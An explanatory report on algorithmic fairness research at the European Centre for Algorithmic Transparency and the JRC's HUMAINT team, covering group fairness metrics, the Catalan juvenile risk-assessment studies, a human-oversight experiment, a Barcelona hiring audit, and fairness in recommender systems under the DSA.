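# Fairness and bias research at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

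## Who did the research and what they mean by fairness

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission launched it in Seville in April 2023 to provide technical support for enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) and to study how the algorithms of online platforms and search engines affect society. Much of the fairness research connected with ECAT predates it and comes from HUMAINT, short for "human behaviour and machine intelligence", a JRC team that began as a three-year project in late 2017 and still works alongside the centre.

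The DSA, in force since November 2022, applies its strictest rules to companies that the European Commission designates as very large online platforms or search engines. They must identify, analyse and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms to society that their services may cause. They are subject to independent audits and the Commission's oversight. *DSA enforcement* (2023), the Commission's statement announcing ECAT's launch, gives examples including the amplification of illegal content, gender-based violence online and harm to the mental health of minors.

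The AI Act covers AI systems more generally. The Commission proposed it in 2021 and it entered into force in 2024, according to the Joint Research Centre's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026). It bans some practices and sets requirements that "high-risk" systems must meet before anyone deploys them in Europe.

### ECAT's two jobs

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2026) says its mission is to contribute to public oversight of platforms by giving technical assistance for DSA enforcement and researching the long-running impact of algorithmic systems. Under enforcement, it lists inspections of algorithmic systems, technical tests, and advice on how regulators and researchers can get secure access to data. It mentions fairness only under research, where it undertakes to develop practical methods for "fair, transparent and accountable" algorithms,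 mainly in recommender systems and information retrieval (search). Fairness is therefore an official research topic at ECAT, but the mission statement does not show whether ECAT's inspectors use these methods when they examine a platform.

ECAT works closely with DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, but does not decide cases. Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024) describe it as contributing expertise to the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role". Its advice also extends beyond the DSA. The European Commission lists ECAT alongside the member states in the make-up of the AI Board, which advises on applying the AI Act.

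The European Commission meant the research to support enforcement of the DSA. The notice for the launch event, *Presentation European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*, promised research at the "direct service" of the DSA. At the launch, the Commission said JRC researchers would build on their "longstanding expertise" in artificial intelligence, though it did not single out their work on fairness. Alberto Pena Fernández, who heads ECAT, told Martínez López of the Spanish paper Alfa y Omega that Seville was chosen because scientists there had been analysing AI for a long time and a base of knowledge already existed.

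### From HUMAINT to ECAT

HUMAINT started in the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies under Emilia Gómez, a computer scientist with a background in music information retrieval. Bias was on the agenda before the team had finished hiring. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announces a public debate on 9 November 2017 at which Carlos Castillo was to speak on algorithmic bias in machine learning and Xavier Serra on cultural bias in computational models. The main dates after that are these:

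- March 2018: HUMAINT holds its kick-off workshop in Barcelona with specialists in cognitive science, machine learning, human-computer interaction and economics, as Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* recounts. Gómez, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour*, report the outcome.
- December 2018: Songül Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveys the ways of defining and testing algorithmic fairness. The JRC publishes it as a working paper.
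- January 2021: Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAINT*, set out the project's aims and methods.
- Late 2022: ECAT advertises its first jobs. Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters* places it inside the JRC's existing site.
- April 2023: the Commission inaugurates ECAT on the 18th.
- July 2024: ECAT is a partner of the third European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, in Mainz, and plans to chair a session there, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *EWAF'24*.
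- June 2025: the ECAT researcher Erasmo Purificato is on the programme of a conference in New York with a paper on fairness in graph neural networks, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency announces together with a tutorial on data access under the DSA.
- March 2026: the JRC's algorithmic transparency unit advertises for a researcher to work on "human behaviour and machine intelligence", with fairness among the topics, in the Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026).
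- 2026: the fairness workshop, now the European Conference on Algorithmic Fairness, meets in Ghent for its fifth edition. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is again an event partner.

The vacancy is good evidence that HUMAINT's line of work continues inside the ECAT unit. *Alberto Pena*, CERRE's profile of ECAT's head, treats "Algorithmic Transparency" and ECAT as two names for the same unit.

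The people overlap as well. Gómez has led HUMAINT from the start, and according to TEDAI's *Emilia Gomez*, an undated speaker biography, the team supports both the AI Act and the DSA "as part of" ECAT. Tolan's survey was part of HUMAINT, and in it Tolan thanks Gómez, Castillo and Marius Miron for comments. The four later studied risk prediction in Catalan juvenile justice together. Isabelle Hupont links that group to the later one through a paper she wrote with Tolan, Hatice Gunes and Gómez, which AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring AI, lists among its work on trustworthy AI. Three months before ECAT's launch, Gómez Gutierrez, Hupont Torres and Escobar Planas (2023) named HUMAINT as their research group in *Human and machine behavior*, and all three co-wrote the 2024 ECAT publication. Its second author, Josep Soler Garrido, has worked on technical standards for the AI Act, on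 which the JRC co-organised a workshop in 2022, and on a 2025 review of methods for auditing platforms.

Departures are harder to trace. Seven people wrote the 2021 HUMAINT report, and only two of them, Gómez and Marina Escobar Planas, are among the ten who wrote the 2024 publication. Tolan and Miron are not, but author lists don't show who had left the JRC by then or where they went.

### Bias, unfairness and discrimination

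Tolan treats bias as a technical concept and fairness as a normative one. Bias is a systematic deviation from a true state. A tool that overstates everyone's risk by ten points is biased in this sense, even if it treats men and women alike. In audits, the word usually refers more specifically to a systematic difference in how a system treats or affects groups. Such a difference may be unfair or unlawful, but measuring it is not enough to establish either.

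Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on an open list of grounds that includes sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The DSA cites this article and includes non-discrimination among the fundamental rights that very large platforms must consider when they assess systemic risks.

Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination, which means treating a person differently because they belong to a protected group, from indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule leads to worse outcomes for such a group. The EU's equality directives allow a neutral rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Tolan's statement that EU law excuses either form only in exceptional cases is therefore too strict for indirect discrimination. A statistical gap between groups may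 point to unlawful discrimination, but it is not enough to establish it.

The two prohibitions can also conflict when an algorithm is involved. Tolan finds that most of the computer science literature opposes withholding sex or ethnic origin from a system to avoid direct discrimination, because other data, such as a postal code, often carry the same information. Leaving these attributes out can also create errors. At the same score on COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-offending for US courts, women re-offend less often than men, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk relative to men's. But using the attribute to correct the result may mean holding people from different groups to different standards, and data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data. Tolan describes one proposed solution to the privacy problem, a cryptographic protocol that lets a regulator check a system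 for fairness while the sensitive attributes stay encrypted. Someone would still have to decide who runs these audits and who pays for them.

European AI policy added a broader term, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". It is one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in the voluntary guidelines published in 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up in 2018. The requirement covers avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible and involving the people they affect, so it goes well beyond comparing error rates. According to AI Watch, the AI Act builds on a subset of the seven requirements, and HUMAINT's contribution included methods for evaluating bias by gender or age in data, algorithms and research communities.

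### Three tests of group fairness

Group fairness tests compare a system's results between groups. Tolan explains them with the example of a system that predicts whether a defendant will re-offend. A is the defendant's group, and Y is the actual outcome, with Y = 1 if the defendant re-offends. The system calculates a risk score R and flags the defendant as high risk if R is above a threshold. Ŷ is the resulting prediction, with Ŷ = 1 if the defendant is flagged.

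Equal selection rates, or "demographic parity", means that the system flags the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal error rates means that the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people the system flags among those who do not re-offend, and the false negative rate is the share it misses among those who do:

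P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal precision starts from the prediction instead. Among the people the system flags, the same share should turn out to re-offend in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Tolan's own version of this last test is calibration, which requires that people with the same score re-offend equally often whatever their group:

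P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Tolan treats calibration and "predictive parity", the usual name for equal precision, as the same thing. They are closely related, but a calibrated score can still produce unequal precision. Suppose each score means the same risk in both groups and the system flags everyone who scores 7 or higher. If one group has a larger share of 9s and 10s among its flagged members, precision will be higher in that group.

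The choice between these tests became a public dispute in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not re-offend within two years, COMPAS had rated 42 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with equal scores re-offended at practically the same rate. Both statements can be true at once.

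Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that really re-offends. The correctly flagged people then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. If precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone who does not re-offend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

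If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. An invented example with 100 people in each group:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who re-offend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| People the system flags | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
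| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Someone in group a who would not re-offend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group b. Raising group b's false positive rate to 20 per cent would mean flagging 16 of the 80 members who would not re-offend. With the same 16 correct flags, the group's precision would drop to 50 per cent. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Tolan cites general proofs by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova, and concludes that the choice of test depends on the moral context of the decision.

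Each test also has weaknesses. Comparing selection rates leaves out what people actually do. A decision-maker could release the truly low-risk members of one group and a random selection of the other, pass the test, and leave the second group with a bad record that seems to justify harsher treatment later. Error rates depend on who is in the data. If the police arrest more innocent people and the system correctly rates them low risk, the false positive rate falls although nobody is better off. Calibration often holds without special effort, so requiring it may change little. A lender or a court can also keep a score calibrated while deliberately leaving out information that would separate good risks from bad.

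All three tests concern averages. The main alternative in Tolan's survey is individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. It avoids averages, but someone has to choose which characteristics count when measuring similarity.

Y records re-arrest rather than re-offending, so if the police watch one group more closely, that group's measured base rate goes up. Defendants who stay in jail have no outcome to record. The error-rate and precision tests both use these records as the truth, so a system can pass either one and still reproduce the way the police or the judges behaved.

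Tolan limits the survey to systems that classify people for a decision, leaving out recommender systems, which are now ECAT's main subject. The survey does mention a study of image search results for occupations, in which a search for "CEO" returned mostly men. No one in that example is applying for anything, and there is no true outcome to measure errors against.

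## Testing a decision system for bias and finding the cause

To test a decision system for bias, a tester first chooses which groups to compare and what to measure. The tester then compares the system with the practice it would replace, looks for the cause of any gap between the groups, tries a remedy and checks whether human reviewers catch any remaining bias. HUMAINT researchers followed most of these steps using records of young offenders in Catalonia, and a later JRC experiment examined human review.

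### Choosing the groups and the test

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 4,753 people who finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile justice system in 2010. All had committed their offences between the ages of 12 and 17, and the records show who had reoffended by the end of 2015. Staff had also assessed 855 of them using SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, towards the end of the sentence. The comparisons cover only these 855, who on average posed a higher risk of violence than the rest.

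In SAVRY, a professional rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high and notes whether six protective factors are present. The manual sets benchmarks for the ratings. For example, a young person's history of violence is rated low if they have committed no earlier violent acts, moderate for one or two, and high for three or more. The professional then gives an overall rating, using judgement rather than a fixed formula. The researchers used both the sum of the 24 ratings and this overall rating for comparison.

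The researchers compared women with men and foreigners with Spanish nationals, and looked separately at Latin Americans and Maghrebis (people from north-west Africa). They left out other Europeans, of whom there were only 37. They compared the groups' selection rates and two error rates, expressing each comparison as a ratio. A false positive ratio of 2 for foreigners means that, among people who do not reoffend, foreigners are twice as likely as Spaniards to be wrongly rated high risk. The researchers treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from US law and has no legal status in Catalonia.

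### Comparing the models with the professionals

The team trained seven standard types of model: logistic regression, a small neural network, two support vector machines, nearest neighbours, random forest and naive Bayes. They trained each type separately on the SAVRY record, on demographics and criminal history, and on both together. Each time, they trained on nine-tenths of the cases and tested on the remaining tenth, rotating until every case had been tested, and they repeated the whole process 50 times.

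They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of SAVRY ratings | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall rating | 0.66 |
| Best model, SAVRY record only | 0.66 |
| Best model, demographics and criminal history only | 0.70 |
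| Best model, both | 0.71 |

The headline comparison is 0.71 against 0.64, but the professional's overall rating is closer to what a model would replace, and the gain over that rating is 0.05. The comparison also somewhat favours the models because they were trained to predict reoffending in general, while SAVRY was designed to gauge the risk of violence.

The models treated groups less equally than the professionals did. Among people who did not reoffend, the models were almost twice as likely to rate foreigners high risk as Spanish nationals. Among those who did reoffend, they were less likely to miss foreigners. They also wrongly flagged women less often than men. SAVRY mostly stayed inside the acceptable band and was judged "in general fair", but there were exceptions. The professionals' overall rating wrongly flagged women less often than men, by a margin slightly outside the band, and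 both the sum and the overall rating wrongly flagged Maghrebis too often.

### Looking for the cause

One cause is the difference in base rates. In the Catalan data 40 per cent of men reoffended and 20 per cent of women. The figure was 46 per cent for foreigners (55 per cent for Maghrebis) and 32 per cent for Spaniards. A constructed example with the same base rates as the women and men shows what follows, even for a system that works equally well in both groups by two of the usual measures:

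| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Reoffenders the system catches | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| People the system flags | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Precision | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

The second group has more reoffenders, so the system flags more people there and makes more mistakes. The group also has fewer people who would not reoffend, so those mistakes produce a higher false positive rate. As in the earlier example, equalising the false positive rates would make precision unequal. With 6 wrong flags instead of 16, precision in the second group would rise to 80 per cent.

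The formula behind this, set out earlier, comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). In the Florida data on COMPAS, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova shows that when the groups' reoffending rates differ like this, their error rates must also differ at any cut-off where precision is equal, so moving the cut-off cannot solve the problem.

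She also calculates how the gap affects sentences when a flag brings a heavier penalty. If flagged offenders get six months and everyone else gets two, the average sentence among people who would never reoffend is 4 × (0.27 − 0.10), or about 0.7 months, longer in the second group. If a flag brings help instead, a false positive may do little harm and a missed case may be the worse mistake. SAVRY informs both treatment plans and release decisions, so the statistics alone can't show which error matters more in Catalonia.

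The conflict is narrower than people sometimes assume. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that a risk score can be calibrated in every group while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates across groups. The conflict remains in the example because precision and error rates describe the same decisions.

Chouldechova's formula, applied to the Catalan base rates, gives a ratio of 1.8 between the false positive rates for foreigners and Spaniards if precision and false negative rates are equal across the two groups. The false negative rates were unequal, so this is only a rough check, but the result is close to the "almost twice" that Tolan and colleagues found.

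The inputs are a second possible cause. When the logistic regression model was given all the inputs, it relied almost entirely on demographics and criminal history, including sex and whether the person was Maghrebi or Latin American. The only SAVRY entry among its ten most important inputs was the professional's overall rating. Removing sex and nationality would not be enough to remove the bias, because other inputs correlate with them. Even the models that used only the SAVRY record, which contains neither, produced uneven results for Maghrebis.

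The Catalan data, like those on COMPAS, count re-arrests, and no analysis of the model can correct for uneven policing.

### Trying a remedy

In 2020 the same team used the data again to separate the effects of the two causes, base rates and inputs. To test base rates, they duplicated cases in the training data until both groups had the same reoffending rate. To test the inputs, they used a technique called "learning fair representations", which re-encodes the data to remove information about group membership. They meant both methods as diagnostic tools and did not recommend them as fixes.

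Each method reduced the gaps, so both causes seem to be real. Neither guaranteed a fair result:

- With some inputs the correction for sex overshot, and women became the group more likely to be wrongly flagged.
- Equalising base rates between Spaniards and foreigners as a whole still left Maghrebis outside the acceptable band.
- When the models used only the SAVRY record, equalising base rates changed little.
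- Some of the improvement came from treating Spaniards worse. In one setting, re-encoding the data raised their false positive rate without lowering that of foreigners.

The two methods produced similar fairness ratios, but they differed in ways that a tester who looked only at those ratios would have missed. Equalising base rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average, and re-encoding lowered it by about 0.06. But re-encoding made the models rely more on things a young person can change, such as substance use, whereas equalising base rates made group membership the most important input.

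### Uncertainty in small groups

All these ratios are reliable only if each group has enough people. Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the Catalan data with a different model, using 4,652 records, a fifth of them set aside for testing. They examined 41 groups, defined by sex, age, origin and province, each with at least 100 people in the test data. The uncertainty was so large that they called reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible".

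The constructed example has the same problem. With 100 people in each group, the gap of 17 percentage points between the false positive rates has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. The Catalan results for women are even less certain, because the sample had only 108 women, about 22 of whom reoffended. A false negative rate of 40 per cent among 22 people is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 20 to 60 per cent.

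The error bars in the 2019 study show how much the results vary when the researchers retrain the models on the same 855 people, but not the uncertainty from having data on only those 855. The finding on foreigners looks more reliable than the one on women, because the groups are larger and the gap is about the size expected from the base rates.

Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for every group instead of a verdict, making sure small groups are well represented in the test data as well as the training data, and collecting more data where they are not. Their second case shows that this can work. Using a national health register with at least 2,000 test subjects per group, they could tell that a model predicting depression worked much better for some groups than for others, with AUCs from 0.6 to 0.75. For a small minority in a single region, however, there may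 never be enough cases, and a wide interval does not show that the system is fair.

### Whether human reviewers correct the advice

The Catalan team concluded from its 2020 work that machine learning in criminal justice still needs human oversight to avoid discrimination. In January 2025, the JRC published a large test of that safeguard, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, for which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. The EU Policy Lab, the JRC group that ran the study, credits colleagues at ECAT with supporting it (*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025).

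The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" one used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" one left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicants had done well. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair model and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

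The advice had little influence on the professionals. Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

The advice was weak, but it changed who the professionals chose. When deciding alone, they favoured women, although 51 per cent had said they preferred male applicants. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The professionals also favoured Germans when deciding alone. The fair model did not remove that bias, and the generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions, so fair advice neither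 restrained nor worsened their prejudices.

Nor did the advice improve performance:

| Average result per chosen applicant | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Lending: if they had always followed the advice | – | 115 | 120 |
| Hiring: sums completed | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Hiring: if they had always followed the advice | – | 61 | 65 |

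The figures for following the advice probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people. The label "fair" should also be treated with some caution. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, explains that the researchers first tried a bias-mitigation toolkit but could not protect gender and nationality satisfactorily at the same time. They therefore dropped both inputs, a remedy the Catalan study had found insufficient.

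It is also unclear how far the 55 per cent applies to real workplaces, where decisions have larger consequences and employers may expect staff to use the system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated models that favoured candidates of a particular race, and concluded that biased recommendations limit human agency. In some settings, people may well defer to biased advice more than they did in the JRC experiment.

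In follow-up interviews, 13 of the JRC participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations:

- test the final decisions for bias after people have intervened, as well as testing the model beforehand;
- write guidelines on when to override the system, and review the overrides;
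- give reviewers feedback on their decisions and their own biases;
- tie oversight of AI to wider measures against discrimination, so that reviewers don't simply reproduce the organisation's habits.

These proposals draw on the interviews and workshops with experts and policymakers. The experiment supports monitoring final decisions, but it did not test whether any of the measures would reduce discrimination.

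### Testing the whole process

Monitoring final decisions can still miss a lot. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, using about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022. Each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into search terms and searches TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns a filtered list of profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer decides.

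Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. That corresponds to a selection ratio of about 0.93, well above the 0.80 that US guidelines use as a benchmark for adverse impact. The shortlisting stage looks different:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
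| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Women did as well as men in part-time work and in jobs paying under €15,000, but worse in full-time or better-paid jobs. An audit of overall hiring would have missed this. An audit's result would also depend on the year, because the gap in shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the rates roughly halved for both sexes.

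Almost a quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender, and none include qualifications or experience, which might explain part of the difference. The reassuring hiring figure is also uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after it sends the shortlist to the employer. The data include no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. They may have been excluded from the service or removed when the dataset was prepared.

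Galdón-Clavell could not establish which part of the process caused the disparities. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters or keywords they use. The company's matching and ranking methods are proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditors had access to them.

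## Auditing recommender systems and search engines for unfair outcomes

Recommender systems and search engines rank items, and lower-ranked items get less attention. A tester therefore has to measure different things than in the Catalan data, where each young person had one record and one known outcome. On a live platform, the ranking can change with every user and every software update, and users' clicks influence later rankings. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, therefore examine algorithms as part of the service people use. They contrast this with most research on fairness in machine learning, which tests models under controlled conditions.

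A ranking can be unfair to two groups of people. Provider fairness concerns those who supply the ranked items, such as sellers, musicians or job applicants. Consumer fairness concerns those who use the ranking, and includes whether women get recommendations as useful as those men get.

### Exposure

Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its position. A common assumption is that attention falls with rank according to the weight 1/log₂(1 + rank). Suppose two groups supply two items each to a list of four:

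| Rank | Weight | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 39.0% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 16.8% |

If one group has the top two places, it gets about 64 per cent of the exposure and the other group gets 36 per cent. A test that only counts how many items each group has on the list would miss this gap. Alternating the groups narrows the split to 59 and 41 per cent, and giving one group the first and last places narrows it to 56 and 44. No fixed order makes exposure equal, but a platform could even it out by reversing the order for half of its users. A tester therefore needs many result pages to check whether exposure evens out.

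Equal exposure is not always the right goal, because users may get worse results if one group's items answer a search better. A platform could instead give exposure in proportion to relevance, but it often estimates relevance from clicks, which depend on earlier exposure. The weights are also only an assumption about attention, and may fit a page of search results better than a feed that plays one video at a time.

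### Why a diverse list can be unfair

The four-item list is as diverse as it can be if diversity means equal numbers from each group. In the JRC-led paper *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023) argue that diversity and fairness are distinct but overlapping values. Increasing diversity can help produce fair outcomes but does not guarantee them.

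Researchers developed fairness measures to deal with social problems, whereas many diversity measures come from fields such as ecology and describe how varied a collection is. Search engineers first diversified results to handle ambiguous queries and avoid repetition. A search for "jaguar" might return both cars and cats, which helps the user but does not concern protected groups.

Diversity and fairness overlap most when diversity means equal representation. Equal representation matches group fairness only if the groups supply equal numbers of candidates, although Porcaro and colleagues treat the two as identical. If 20 women and 80 men apply and a shortlist has five of each, it includes 25 per cent of the women and about 6 per cent of the men. Demographic parity would require two women and eight men.

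They also cite Castillo's view that fairness means including protected groups effectively, not just having them present. If a platform responded to a discrimination complaint by making its recommendations more varied, it would still have to show that the affected group gets more exposure.

### ECAT's studies of recommender models

ECAT researchers presented two fairness studies in this area in 2025. In both, they tested models on existing datasets, so neither study is an audit of a live platform.

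The June paper introduced FAME ("Fairness-Aware Messages"), a method for reducing bias in graph neural networks that classify users. These models treat users and products as points joined by links such as clicks, and learn about each point by passing messages between neighbours. FAME changes those messages during training. A platform might classify users in this way before choosing recommendations or advertisements for them.

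FAME also appears in Erasmo Purificato's doctoral thesis at Magdeburg, *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (2025). Purificato first measured unfairness between two age groups in two existing models, CatGCN and RHGN. The models predicted users' gender from their clicks on the shopping sites Alibaba (166,958 users) and JD (38,322 users). RHGN had smaller gaps between the age groups on all four fairness measures. On Alibaba, for example, selection rates differed by 1.8 percentage points for RHGN and 4.6 for CatGCN.

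Two further results affect how anyone should read such scores:

- On Alibaba, the models had almost the same gap in true positive rates, about 13 to 14 points, but in opposite directions. Each disadvantaged a different age group, which a score without a plus or minus sign would hide.
- The Alibaba data originally had seven age groups. Merging them into two put a group with a selection rate of 81 per cent into a larger group with a rate of 89 per cent, so its disadvantage disappeared from the results.

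The second study, *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?* (Malitesta, Marras and colleagues, 2024), examines recommender systems that use diffusion models, which are better known for generating images. Such a system adds noise to a user's record of past choices and learns to remove it. The reconstructed record contains scores for items the user has not tried, and the system recommends those with the highest scores. The study tested an early model of this kind, DiffRec, and a lighter version, L-DiffRec, which first groups similar items together. Purificato, a co-author, presented the work as a poster in September 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025). The award went to a different ECAT paper, on reducing unwanted recommendations.

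The researchers compared the two models with nine others on about a million film ratings from MovieLens and 354,000 visits to places in Tokyo recorded on Foursquare. They measured accuracy by nDCG, which rewards a list for placing items the user really chose near the top. For consumer fairness they took the difference in accuracy between women and men. For provider fairness they looked at how often the top 20 included niche items, meaning the least popular 80 per cent. Three of the models show the pattern:

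| Data and model | Accuracy (nDCG, %) | Gap between women and men (points) | Niche items in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: DiffRec | 13.19 | 2.03 | 6.2% |
| Films: L-DiffRec | 12.85 | 2.25 | 10.8% |
| Films: UltraGCN, a graph model | 12.82 | 1.37 | 13.7% |
| Tokyo: DiffRec | 11.53 | 0.22 | 10.8% |
| Tokyo: L-DiffRec | 10.77 | 0.02 | 17.0% |
| Tokyo: UltraGCN | 10.85 | 0.29 | 5.4% |

DiffRec was the most accurate model on both datasets by this measure. It was also among the less fair models on films, but its gap between women and men was unremarkable in Tokyo. L-DiffRec did better than DiffRec on every fairness measure except the accuracy gap on films. Malitesta and colleagues conclude that careful design can solve the unfairness and even reverse it. That conclusion is too strong, because the results differed between the two datasets. UltraGCN was fairer than both diffusion models on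 films but less fair than both in Tokyo, so a good result on one service may not carry over to another.

The results have no confidence intervals, and only about 880 of the Tokyo users were women. The gaps are also absolute differences, the practice Purificato criticises in the thesis, so they don't show whether women or men got worse recommendations. Unpopular films are not a legally protected group. *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes fairness research on these models as still limited and calls for a common benchmark.

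### What Article 34 of the DSA requires

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must consider recommender systems, content moderation, the selection of advertisements, the enforcement of terms and conditions, and data practices. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and a company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover.

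The law does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap matters. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) find in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the law also leaves open which rights to prioritise and which indicators can credibly show an infringement. They distinguish an interference with a right, which can be more or less serious, from a violation, which is a legal conclusion. An exposure gap between women and men could be evidence of an interference but would not by itself establish a violation.

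Their own proposal is a decision tree. An assessor uses it to identify the relevant part of the platform, the people affected and the right at stake, and then to consider the justification and the severity and reversibility of the harm. They developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts and tried it on two user scenarios, but not on a platform's real assessment.

### Four ways to audit a platform

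Panigutti and colleagues wrote their review at the JRC to connect existing audit methods with the DSA. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus, collected 300 studies, selected 40 for full reading and added others from the references. It is a narrative review, so it is less comprehensive than a systematic one, and it leaves out platforms' internal audits. The authors state that the views are their own, not an official position of the Commission.

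They sort audits into four designs according to purpose:

- Risk-uncovering studies look for harms that nobody has documented. They often start by chance. Users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting different scores, and warned others in their reviews.
- Reverse engineering studies work out which inputs change the results. In one study, researchers ran matched TikTok accounts and varied their language, location and behaviour. Following other accounts had the strongest effect on recommendations.
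- Interface design studies examine how a screen steers users, and so what data the algorithm receives. One analysis of YouTube argued that the comment section rewards provocation, because the comments with the most engagement appear at the top and a downvote does not cancel an upvote.
- Risk-measuring studies estimate how much an algorithm contributes to a known risk. One compared the moderation of comments on left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos, taking account of hate speech and engagement.

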